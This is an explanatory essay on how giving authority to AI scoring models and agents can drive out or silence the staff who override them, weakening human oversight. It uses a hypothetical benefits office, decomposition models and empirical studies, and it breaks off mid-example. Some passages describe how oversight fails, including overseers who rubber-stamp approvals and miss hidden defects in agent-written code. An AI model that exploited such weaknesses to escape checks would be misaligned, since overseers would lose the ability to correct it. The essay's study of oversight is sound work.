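# How Deploying an AI Decision-Maker Filters Out the Humans Who Would Object to It

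## What it means for an AI decision-maker to filter out objectors

Organizations increasingly let software make decisions their staff used to make, such as who receives a benefit or which job applicant gets an interview. The software may be a large language model, a statistical score or a short list of fixed rules. An AI decision-maker is any such system whose output people act on unless somebody intervenes, whether or not a person formally signs the decision. Most organizations keep staff near the system who can, at least in principle, disagree with it. Managers may fire or bypass these staff, they may quit or stop objecting, and some will come to trust the output. If this happens first to the people most inclined to disagree, an organization can keep the same number of overseers and catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

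In a hypothetical county benefits office, ten caseworkers handle 4,000 claims for housing support a month, 400 each. A statistical scoring model rates every claim from 0 to 100 for how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. If the score is above 70, the software drafts a refusal letter, which goes out at six that evening unless the caseworker stops it. Nine of the caseworkers each depart from the model's recommendation about 8 times a month. The tenth, Ruth, does so 40 times, mostly for seasonal farm workers, whose income varies from month to month. She thinks they get high scores for that reason alone, but nobody in the office has checked whether she is right.

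Each of those departures is an override, a person's decision that differs from the system's recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override. It is 10% for Ruth, 2% for each of her colleagues and 2.8% for the office. Ruth is an objector, a staff member who disputes the system's outputs or its use and would act on that view if free to. Her objection is sound if she is right about the claim or the model, and unsound if her override makes the decision worse.

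### Authority in practice

The model's authority comes from the office's routines. The manual describes the score as advice, and Ruth's name is on every letter, but if she does nothing, the refusal goes out by default. Her manager also sets a quota of twenty finished claims a day. Agreeing with the score takes a minute, while overriding it can mean an hour on the phone to a farm about payslips. Caseworkers can agree with one click, but they have to fill in a form explaining any disagreement to a supervisor. Without the default, the quota and the form, the same model would have much less authority, with no change in its accuracy.

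Quotas matter because checking takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants twenty minutes to check a language model's marking of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found that approach frustrating and ineffective. A signature at the end of such a process is weak evidence that the signer had control. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment with a drone crash in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than overseers who had one.

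Human oversight is people's ability to notice, question, correct and stop what a system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, but a rule can put a person in the role without making that person effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, though how much of each a job demands varies with the setting. Ruth needs causal power, which she has as long as she can stop the letter. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the claim, the model and the effects of stepping in. She needs self-control, meaning that her actions are her own. Exhaustion can take that away, and so can a threat from someone else, as *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that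 she is willing to make the effort.

People will disagree most about the intentions. Ruth would say that hers fit the job better than anyone's. Her manager, seeing that her override rate is five times her colleagues', may think she has a grudge against the software. Ditz and colleagues, who study how attackers could target oversight, count disgruntled employees among the insider threats that deserve special attention. An organization that takes this advice has to tell disgruntled employees from conscientious ones, and it can't do that from the override log alone.

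### What people object to, and how objection disappears

Ruth objects to particular decisions. She overrides the model on farm workers' claims but is content with it on most others. Suppose her colleague Daniel objects to the system itself. He thinks the office should withdraw it because nobody can explain a score to a claimant. But he rarely overrides it, because the form takes too long. A third colleague, Carol, refuses to work with any AI and has asked for a transfer.

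Writers on the subject often treat evidence about one of these attitudes as evidence about the others. The override log records Ruth's disagreement but hardly any of Daniel's. A staff survey about trust in AI would pick up Daniel and Carol but could easily count Ruth as a satisfied user. If Carol resigns in protest, her resignation is good evidence that the technology drives some people out, but weak evidence that wrong refusals will now slip through, because she was not reading the scores anyway. Any of the three attitudes could come from a good reason or from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

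Objection can leave the office by several routes:

- Dismissal: the manager fires Ruth, or picks her post when the budget shrinks.
- Sidelining: Ruth keeps her job but loses access, information or power over the decision. The office might pass all overrides to a technical team that watches monthly totals and never opens a file.
- Resignation: she leaves of her own accord.
- Silence: she still thinks the scores are wrong and lets the letters go.
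- Conversion: she stays and changes, so that she comes to object less because she no longer sees much to object to.

Filtering is any process by which objectors lose their place or their influence in decisions faster than other staff do. It can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the county reduces its wage bill by cutting the longest-serving caseworkers, who learned to distrust the score over their years of service. Objectors would then leave faster than other staff, even though nobody considered their opinions.

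Ruth's overrides stop whether she has fallen silent or been converted, so the log looks the same in both cases. If she is only silent, she needs safety or time to object again. If she has been converted, she may need skills she has lost, because conversion can happen through deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task after a machine has taken it over. It can also happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. But conversion can be an improvement. If an analyst shows Ruth that most of the farm workers she approved were ineligible, and she changes her practice, the office has lost an objector but makes more accurate decisions.

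The office's average override rate can also fall without any caseworker changing her mind. Suppose Ruth leaves and her replacement overrides 8 times a month like everyone else. The office's rate drops from 2.8% to 2%. Statisticians call this a composition effect, meaning the part of a change in a group's average that comes from a change in who belongs to the group.

### Exit, voice and the people who make the place

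The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A person who is unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). When people leave, management learns that something is wrong but little about what. Complaints give more detail, though they usually take more time and effort. Loyalty keeps people from leaving, which gives their complaints longer to have an effect. Hirschman also saw that the members who care most about quality, and who would complain most usefully, are often the first to go. In the benefits office, Ruth's manager would learn only of a vacancy from her resignation letter, but could learn about a fault in the model from her override forms, if anyone read them.

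Hirschman's scheme fits the office imperfectly. Exit in his sense is a choice, so it does not cover a caseworker who is dismissed. A caseworker who is sidelined may keep complaining, which he calls voice, to no effect. Some later versions of the scheme add neglect, which more closely describes the caseworker who stays, says nothing and stops reading the files.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory describes how such movements change an organization over the years. In a presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, published in 1987, he argued that the attributes of an organization's people determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes the cycle he described: organizations attract and select people who resemble their current members, and lose those who don't fit.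 The theory implies that an organization's members become more psychologically alike, which Schneider thought could endanger the organization.

Researchers have cited Schneider's theory far more often than they have tested it. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cite the theory and found 321 that drew hypotheses from it. Of those, 77 tested some part of the theory, and one directly tested whether the cycle makes people within an organization more alike. Several studies also linked this similarity to better performance, contrary to Schneider's warning.

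Studies that separate the steps of the cycle are more useful here. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, tracked personality in organizations over several waves of data. They found that personalities within organizations grew more alike, to varying degrees, and that hiring contributed more to this than departures did. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, used German panel data from 2005 to 2017 to distinguish people who joined, left or stayed in an occupation. People whose personalities differed from those of others in their occupation were more likely to leave. Those who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike, which is the counterpart of conversion.

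This evidence concerns personality traits, and Rossetti and colleagues studied occupations rather than employers, so it doesn't establish whether opinions about a scoring model sort people in the same way. Still, the finding about hiring is a reason to examine who fills vacancies. A benefits office could lose its objectors without pushing anyone out if it filled each ordinary vacancy with someone who likes the score.

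Jackson and Chung also warn that an apparent clash of personalities inside an organization may really be a clash between occupations. If the caseworkers distrust the model and the data team likes it, a reorganization that shrinks casework will reduce the number of objectors, and a researcher who measured only attitudes would misidentify the cause.

### The argument in five premises

The case that an AI decision-maker filters out its own critics, and that this matters, runs as follows.

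1. Some objections are sound.
2. Giving the system authority raises the cost of objecting.
3. Objectors therefore lose their place or their influence faster than other staff do.
4. The staff who remain object less.
5. Nothing restores the lost objection.

So human oversight weakens.

Losing objectors does harm only if their objections improve decisions on balance. A single good catch would show that some objections are sound, but it wouldn't be enough to support the conclusion. Suppose an auditor re-examines Ruth's 40 overrides and finds 30 right and 10 wrong. If every error does equal harm, then when she leaves, the office loses 30 corrections a month and avoids 10 mistakes. If the numbers were reversed, the office would be better off without her. To refute the premise, an opponent would have to show that overrides make decisions worse nearly everywhere, including on claims like the farm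 workers', where a caseworker may know something missing from the model's data.

Objecting takes time and paperwork and can put a person's standing at risk, and these burdens should be compared before and after the system gained authority. The comparison could well show that objecting did not become harder. Before the model arrived, Ruth may have had to contradict a supervisor face to face, and some people find a score easier to dispute than a boss. A system that displays the grounds for a recommendation also gives her something specific to rebut. If objecting became no harder, any later loss of objectors needs another explanation.

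To say that objectors go faster is to claim a difference in rates, and the "therefore" adds a claim about what causes it. The premise fails if caseworkers who override often keep their jobs, their access and their say for as long as comparable caseworkers who seldom override. Employers lost awkward staff long before they had software, so the premise also fails as a claim about AI if the gap was just as wide before the system was introduced. Loyalty could even reverse the gap, because a caseworker who believes that only she can prevent farm workers from being wrongly refused has a reason to stay.

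The number of overrides is an unreliable measure of whether the remaining staff object less, because it also falls when the model improves. If a technician corrects the scores for seasonal income, for example, Ruth has less to override. A better measure is the share of wrong recommendations that staff stop. If that share holds steady after the objectors are gone, the premise is false. This could happen if colleagues who used to leave the farm workers' files to Ruth start reading them. The share can also fall through conversion alone, while every objector keeps her job and her access. Oversight would then weaken without any filtering, and protecting objectors' jobs would not prevent this.

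The claim that nothing restores the lost objection is the easiest of the five premises to challenge, because a single working remedy would refute it. Claimants appeal, auditors draw samples, unions take up cases, and a new manager may try to hire skeptics. Whether these remedies refute the claim depends on how much of the lost objection they replace and how soon. An appeal that takes eight months helps only the claimants who file one and can wait that long for rent money. To refute the premise for the benefits office, someone would have to show that these checks catch about as many wrong refusals as Ruth did, early enough to prevent harm to the claimants.

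## Telling departures from changes of mind

Suppose a larger benefits agency, with 100 reviewers, uses the same kind of scoring model, and its override rate falls from 9% to 5.54% in a year. The rate could have fallen by this amount because the objectors left, a technician improved the model, the mix of claims changed, or the reviewers who stayed started to object less.

The most welcome explanation for a fall in overrides is that the model has improved. Suppose 1,000 of the model's first 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers override 900 recommendations, including 600 of the wrong ones, so they stop 60% of the errors and 400 get through. A year later, they override 554 out of 10,000, including 350 wrong ones. If the technician has cut the model's errors to 500, reviewers now stop 70% of them and 150 get through. If the model still makes 1,000 errors, reviewers stop only 35% and 650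 get through.

A reviewer's override rate can fall because the mix of claims changes, even if the model and the reviewer stay the same. Suppose a reviewer overrides 30% of farm workers' claims and 2% of all others. If farm workers make up a fifth of her files, her override rate is 7.6%. If they make up a twentieth, it is 3.4%. Her rate would also drop if a manager sent the difficult files to a specialist team.

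### Splitting the fall

To separate departures from changes in the people who stay, hold the model and the claims fixed. Evolutionary biologists have a standard tool for the rest of the problem, the Price equation, named after George Price, who first used it to describe natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a group's average as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

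For the agency, z is a reviewer's override rate at the start and Δz is the change in that rate. The weight w is the reviewer's share of the later group divided by her share of the earlier one, so it is zero for a reviewer who leaves. If 86 of the 100 stay, each one's share rises from 1/100 to 1/86, and w is about 1.16. The first term, the covariance of w and z, is the composition effect. It is negative when reviewers who override often are more likely to leave. The second term is the average change in override rate among those who stay.

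Biologists usually apply the equation to parents and offspring, but *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* points out that an individual can count as its own later descendant. A reviewer who keeps her job can therefore be treated as her own descendant. Recruits have no earlier selves in the group, so the equation needs an extra term for them, as it does for immigrants in the biological versions that *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes.

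In the invented figures below, every reviewer handles the same number of claims. Twenty of the 100 reviewers are skeptics, who often override the AI. None of the recruits is a skeptic.

| Step | Reviewers | Average override rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 20 skeptics at 25%, 80 others at 5% | 100 | 9.00% | |
| Six skeptics and eight others leave | 86 | 8.26% | −0.74 |
| Remaining skeptics fall to 15%, others to 4% | 86 | 5.79% | −2.47 |
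| Fourteen recruits join, overriding 4% | 100 | 5.54% | −0.25 |

Skeptics left at three times the rate of their colleagues (30% against 10%), but departures account for only 22% of the fall. Recruitment accounts for 7%, and change among the people who stayed accounts for the other 71%. Those people may have changed their minds or just stopped voicing their doubts, which would look the same in the log. A director who protected skeptics from dismissal would not have addressed this larger cause.

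Economists make the same calculation for industries, where productivity changes as weak firms close, new ones open and the survivors change. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, argue that the choice of method greatly affects how much of the change is attributed to entry and exit. In data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, they found that other methods misstated these contributions by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

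The agency's figures show how this can happen. The table compares recruits with the reviewers they joined, whose average was 5.79%. An analyst might instead compare everybody with the original 9%. Recruits would then account for 0.70 points of the fall, departures for 0.64 and conversion among stayers for 2.12. Conversion would still be the largest part, at 61%, but recruitment would seem nearly three times as important as it does in the table.

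### What could upset the result

The example's most important assumption is that all skeptics have the same override rate. If the six who left had each overridden 40% of their cases, the other fourteen would have started at about 18.6%, since the skeptics averaged 25%. Departures would then explain 1.79 points of the fall and conversion 1.42, which reverses the conclusion even though both groups' starting averages and all the final figures are unchanged. An agency that keeps only group averages could not tell these two histories apart.

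If the agency identifies skeptics by picking the twenty reviewers with the highest override rates last year, some of them will be on the list only because they had an unusual run of claims. Their rates will tend to drop the next year even if their opinions stay the same, and the drop will look like a change of mind. The agency can avoid this by using one period to classify reviewers and a later one to measure their starting override rates.

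Small numbers are another difficulty. If leaving had nothing to do with skepticism, six or more of the fourteen leavers would be skeptics about 3% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of a real difference in leaving rates. In Ruth's office of ten, a randomly chosen leaver would be Ruth one time in ten, so her resignation alone is almost no evidence of filtering.

The split also doesn't show what caused the fall. Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity, true by definition, and yields no predictions without further assumptions. The covariance term is the same whether managers pushed skeptics out for overriding or cut the longest-serving staff, who happened to be skeptical. Departures can also affect the conversion term. If the fourteen remaining skeptics became quieter because six allies had gone (even one ally can make dissent easier), the table counts that as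 conversion, although departures caused it. Filtering could therefore be responsible for more than 22% of the fall.

Comparing veterans with newcomers at a single date doesn't solve these problems. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used its language model Claude longer got successful responses more often, and presents this as evidence of learning. But early adopters may have differed from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. The researchers acknowledge that differences between early and late adopters probably play a part, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. To separate learning from selection, a researcher has to follow the same people over time and keep the records of those who quit.

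### Where the share of skeptics settles

One year's departures may have a small effect on the average and still matter if they continue. Suppose the agency fills every vacancy. Let s be the skeptics' share of the staff, a the fraction of skeptics who leave each year, b the fraction of other staff who leave, and h the skeptics' share of recruits. Each year skeptics vacate a·s of all posts, and the total vacated is a·s + b(1 − s). Recruitment gives a fraction h of those posts to new skeptics. The share stops changing when the skeptics who arrive equal the skeptics who leave:

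a·s = h[a·s + b(1 − s)]

Solving for s gives the long-run share:

s* = hb / (a(1 − h) + hb)

With the example's leaving rates (a = 0.30 and b = 0.10), skeptics' long-run share is 7.7% if they make up 20% of recruits and 1.7% if they make up 5%.

In the long run, the ratio of skeptics to others on the staff equals the ratio among recruits multiplied by b/a, which here is one third. If recruits include one skeptic for every four others, the staff ends up with one for every twelve, or 7.7%. The long-run share depends on the ratio of the two leaving rates, so if both rates halved, the agency would still reach 7.7%, but more slowly. At the rates above, the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by about a quarter each year, and an agency that starts with 20% skeptics still has 10.4% after five years.

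Hiring affects the makeup of the staff as much as leaving does. If skeptics left at the same rate as everyone else, an agency that hired 5% skeptics would eventually have a staff with 5% skeptics. This fits what Oh and colleagues found about hiring and personality.

These numbers are also invented, and some of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. The formula treats the leaving rates as constant, although they might rise as skeptics become isolated or fall once the most discontented have gone. It also leaves out skeptics who come to accept the model. If a further tenth of them did so each year, the long-run share of skeptics would be 5.6% instead of 7.7%. If loyalty kept more skeptics in their jobs, so that only 5% left each year against 10% of others, their share would rise to 33%. The formula also assumes that the agency fills its vacancies. If it hired nobody, the share of any group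 that left faster than the rest would fall towards zero.

A fall in the skeptics' share has a larger effect where a few people decide together. If the agency sends disputed claims to panels of three reviewers drawn at random, the chance that a panel includes at least one skeptic is 1 − (1 − s)³, where s is the skeptics' share of reviewers. That chance is 49% when the share is 20%, 21% when it is 7.7%, and 5% when it is 1.7%. At the lowest share, nearly all panels would decide without hearing from anyone inclined to doubt the score.

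### Users who leave a system that serves them badly

The machine learning paper *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a similar process among the users of a service, such as a speech recognizer, whose developers keep retraining it on data from the people who still use it. In each round, the size of a group of users is the number who stayed from the last round plus the number of new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the system's errors on that group rise. The staffing formula also counts leavers and arrivals, but its leaving rates are fixed. In the paper's model, they depend on how well the system serves each group, which in turn depends on who has stayed.

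In one simulation, the model began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations left slightly fewer users in one group, so the next version of the model fitted the other group a little better, and more of the first group left. After 500 rounds, the system had almost no users from that group and served those few badly. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that a fair starting point is unstable if a small shift in the mix of users raises one group's errors enough, given how readily users leave when errors rise.

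Their evidence from real people is more limited. They trained autocomplete systems on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then paid 1,000 people to retype tweets using one of these systems and asked whether they would continue to use it. They did not observe anyone leaving, but used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. A training method that gives extra weight to the largest errors raised the fraction of minority users willing to stay from 0.70 to 0.85 and left the majority slightly worse off.

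The system's overall accuracy can rise while this happens. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that in this same model, a badly served group's errors count for less in the total as the group shrinks. If the system is right 95% of the time for 80 users and 60% of the time for another 20, its overall accuracy is 88%. If ten of the second group leave and accuracy for the other ten drops to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 90%, even though the system has not become more accurate for anyone.

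Later research examines why users leave and where they go. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that the best rule for keeping a group depends on why its members leave. A rule that equalizes one kind of error works better than the others when users leave over that kind of error. When people within a group leave for different reasons, none of the four rules tested keeps the groups in proportion. Similarly, a pay rise won't retain a reviewer who is leaving over wrong refusals.

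*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) extends the model to several competing systems, with users moving towards those that serve them better. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), Narang, Dean and colleagues model users who each pick a favorite platform out of habit with some fixed probability, and otherwise pick whichever platform predicts best for them. They prove that when habit governs at least half of the choices, there are markets in which a platform ends up with no error on the users it sees and arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. In this "overspecialization trap", as they call it, the platform never observes the people it serves badly, so it can't improve its predictions for them.

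They also propose a remedy, in which a platform learns from its rivals' predictions about the users it lacks. This works if the rivals are good enough, for example if one is a known market leader. The benefits agency could try something similar by sending a sample of files to another agency's reviewers, or to Ruth after she has left.

Losing reviewers is only partly like losing users. When people with a certain accent abandon a speech recognizer, it no longer receives their speech, but farm workers keep applying for benefits after Ruth leaves the office. The model makes as many errors as before, and the office loses only the overrides that would have recorded them.

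### When agreement counts as accuracy

To measure the model's accuracy, the agency would have to establish the right answer for a sample of claims, which takes time and money. It may instead use the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, because their decisions are already in the database. In the worked example, that share rose from 91% to 94.46% in a year, even though the model did not change. If the developers then retrain the model on those approvals, it can learn from its own errors as if they were correct.

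An experiment with language models shows how large this illusion can be. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, half from New York about health and vaccination, and half from Boston about local problems. Some people worked unaided, while others saw a model's suggested labels. For the New York excerpts, the researchers scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and mistaken labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when judged against the people who had worked unaided and 0.79 when judged against those who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical in both comparisons. A second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

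The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but most groups of them reported more confidence in their answers. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five people who labeled an excerpt also agreed more often. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had all seen the same suggestion. The task was subjective and even the unaided labels may have been wrong, so some suggestions may have improved people's judgment. But the model's higher score isn't evidence of that, since the model helped produce the answers it was scored against.

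*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba followed 22.8% of the generative AI suggestions that matched the customer's identified problem and 19.1% of those that didn't. The gap was only three to four percentage points in every performance group. Matching the problem is a rough test of a suggestion's quality, but the small gap suggests that a count of accepted suggestions would reveal little about which ones were good.

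Agreement with a tool can be more informative when researchers know which of its outputs were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers who screened reports of child abuse and neglect with the help of a statistical risk score that was sometimes miscalculated. The workers followed the tool only part of the time, and their freedom to contradict it reduced the effect of the faulty scores. The researchers could discover this because they could identify the faulty scores, and an ordinary override log does not contain that information.

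### The records an organization would need

To tell the four explanations apart, the agency would need at least the following:

- Each reviewer's decisions over time, under a stable code, with dates of hiring, transfer and departure. Without the leavers' records, nobody can calculate the composition effect.
- The version of the model, its threshold and the score for every claim, so that analysts can see when the system changed.
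- The type and difficulty of each claim and how it reached the reviewer. Random assignment of some claims would make reviewers easier to compare.
- The right answer for a random sample of claims, including accepted recommendations. Auditors who establish it should not see the score first.
- The reviewer's own judgment on some claims before the score appears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.
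- Time spent, workload, training and reasons for overriding.
- Confidential interviews with stayers and leavers, which can help to separate silence from conversion.

Audits of accepted recommendations matter most because they show what share of the model's errors staff stop. A high override rate can't replace these audits. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

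Measures of effort can also mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that were writing software. Participants ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects did. Approvals are also hard to interpret. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests less and less carefully. The study concludes that repeated clicks on "allow" do not by themselves show that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future.

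For the same reason, the agency should track more than one kind of intervention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Oversight therefore appears to decline with experience if measured only by approvals, but to increase if measured only by interruptions.

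These records show how often each reviewer overrides the model, so a manager could use them to identify objectors and remove them. The agency could reduce this risk by giving the individual records to an independent auditor and letting managers see only the results.

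## Which objections are worth keeping

A manager who used such records to remove the most frequent objectors might be helping claimants. If overrides make decisions worse, an office that loses the people who override will make fewer mistakes. Two careful studies, of recruiters and of bail judges, provide good evidence for this view. Both found that people who overruled a scoring system did worse, on average, than they would have done by following it. The score was advice in both settings, so neither system had as much authority as the model in Ruth's office, but the results bear directly on whether objections are sound.

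### The case for removing objectors

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that fill low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. A testing company's algorithm scored each applicant green, yellow or red based on their answers to a questionnaire. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the score but let them hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

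Recruiters often overruled the test. The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The exception rate, which is this count divided by the largest number possible with those applicants, averaged 22%. Among 445 recruiters, a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying 6% to 7% less time, even when recruiters at the same location chose from similar applicants.

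If these recruiters had noticed something in an interview that the test missed, the people they chose should have stayed in the job longer than the people they passed over. The researchers could check this because some of those passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

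The study is weaker because the researchers could not see job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. But the result held among groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where such cases are less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to more skilled work. These recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad exception.

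*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based risk score recommended that judges release or detain each defendant before trial. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may overrule the score because she predicts a defendant's behavior differently, or only because she wants to release more people. To isolate prediction, the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

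Δ = M(judge) − M(score)

M(judge) is the share of defendants she released who then missed a court date or were arrested again. M(score) is what that share would have been if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest scores. If Δ is positive, her overrides made the predictions worse.

M(score) is hard to measure because the score would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. But judges worked in shifts, and defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone. By comparing lenient judges with strict ones, the researchers could estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

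They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and the other 10% did better. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same proportion of defendants at random.

This is strong evidence against letting everyone override freely, but these judges had little information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Ruth can spend an hour on the phone to a farm, so the 90% figure may be too pessimistic for jobs in which people collect their own evidence.

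### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI system to people alone and to the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

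The average combines two opposite results. When the AI outperformed the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so removing them would have raised accuracy by four points. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so removing them would have lowered accuracy by 17 points.

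Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this skill mattered a lot.

The experiments in their review appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI systems have improved enormously since. A better model can make a reviewer's overrides harmful even if she is as skilled as before. Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong. Let t be the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and f the share of right ones she overrides by mistake. The share of her overrides that are right is then

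q = e·t / (e·t + (1 − e)·f)

If every error does equal harm, her overrides help on balance when q is above one half. In the first year of the larger agency's example, the model was wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers overrode 60% of its wrong recommendations and 3.3% of its right ones. The table keeps the reviewers' skill fixed and varies only the model's error rate.

| Model's error rate | Errors stopped per 10,000 claims | Right recommendations overturned | Share of overrides that are right |
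|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 5% | 300 | 317 | 49% |
| 2% | 120 | 327 | 27% |

If the model's error rate were 5%, the agency would make slightly fewer mistakes without any overrides. At 2%, forbidding overrides would avoid 207 mistakes per 10,000 claims. This might not hold if reviewers became more selective as the model improved, or if the remaining errors were the ones people spot most easily.

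The 2026 studies of Alibaba's customer service agents and of the overseers in *Looks Fine to Me* provide little evidence that people are so selective with generative AI. Neither shows that overrides did harm, but both suggest that people often can't tell which outputs they should override.

### Experts who reject good advice

Managers who want fewer overrides often appeal to algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarizes their work as showing that people sometimes preferred human judgment despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People also relied on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake. The same team later found that people accepted an algorithm more readily if they had some control over its output.

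Losing confidence in a model after it repeats a mistake can be rational. If Ruth sees the model misjudge one farm worker after another, she has a reason to doubt its scores for farm workers. Her doubt becomes aversion if she also stops trusting the model on office workers' claims, where it does well. Most of the overrides in her log concern farm workers, which is some evidence that her doubt is limited to them.

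Experts may also reject advice in general. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* cites a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals discounted advice from both, which made their forecasts less accurate. A manager who blamed these experts' errors on a dislike of AI would be wrong.

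Allen and Choudhury tested 154 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. A machine learning tool read a description of a technical problem and listed likely solutions from a library of about 7,000. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Most staff solved four problems by hand and nearly identical ones with the tool. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. The least experienced did worse, and the most experienced did about the same.

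The least and most experienced staff often sent problems back for manual work even when the tool's suggestion was correct. The newer staff tended to send back problems that took their colleagues longer to solve, which suggests that they couldn't judge the answer. The veterans sent back problems no harder than the ones they kept. When staff tried the tool's solution, those with more experience were more likely to succeed.

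The veterans therefore had the most to add but wasted much of it. In interviews, they said they understood how the company's systems depended on one another and felt responsible if an automated fix damaged something else. If the company dismissed them for ignoring the tool, it would lose its best judges of the tool's answers. Allen and Choudhury expect veterans to accept more advice if they can see how the tool works or have more control over it. The evidence for the first is doubtful, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

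### Rare, large errors

The veterans worried about bringing down an important server, but the experiment measured only whether they solved the problem. Someone who rejects ten good suggestions to avoid one disaster would look like a poor performer in such a test. If most of the value of overrides comes from preventing a few disasters, average accuracy is a poor measure of that value.

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that gave reports to its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers used the scores in deciding which reports to investigate. For some time afterward, a fault in the tool's database queries returned zeros in place of real information, which led it to miscalculate scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and could still look at the original records.

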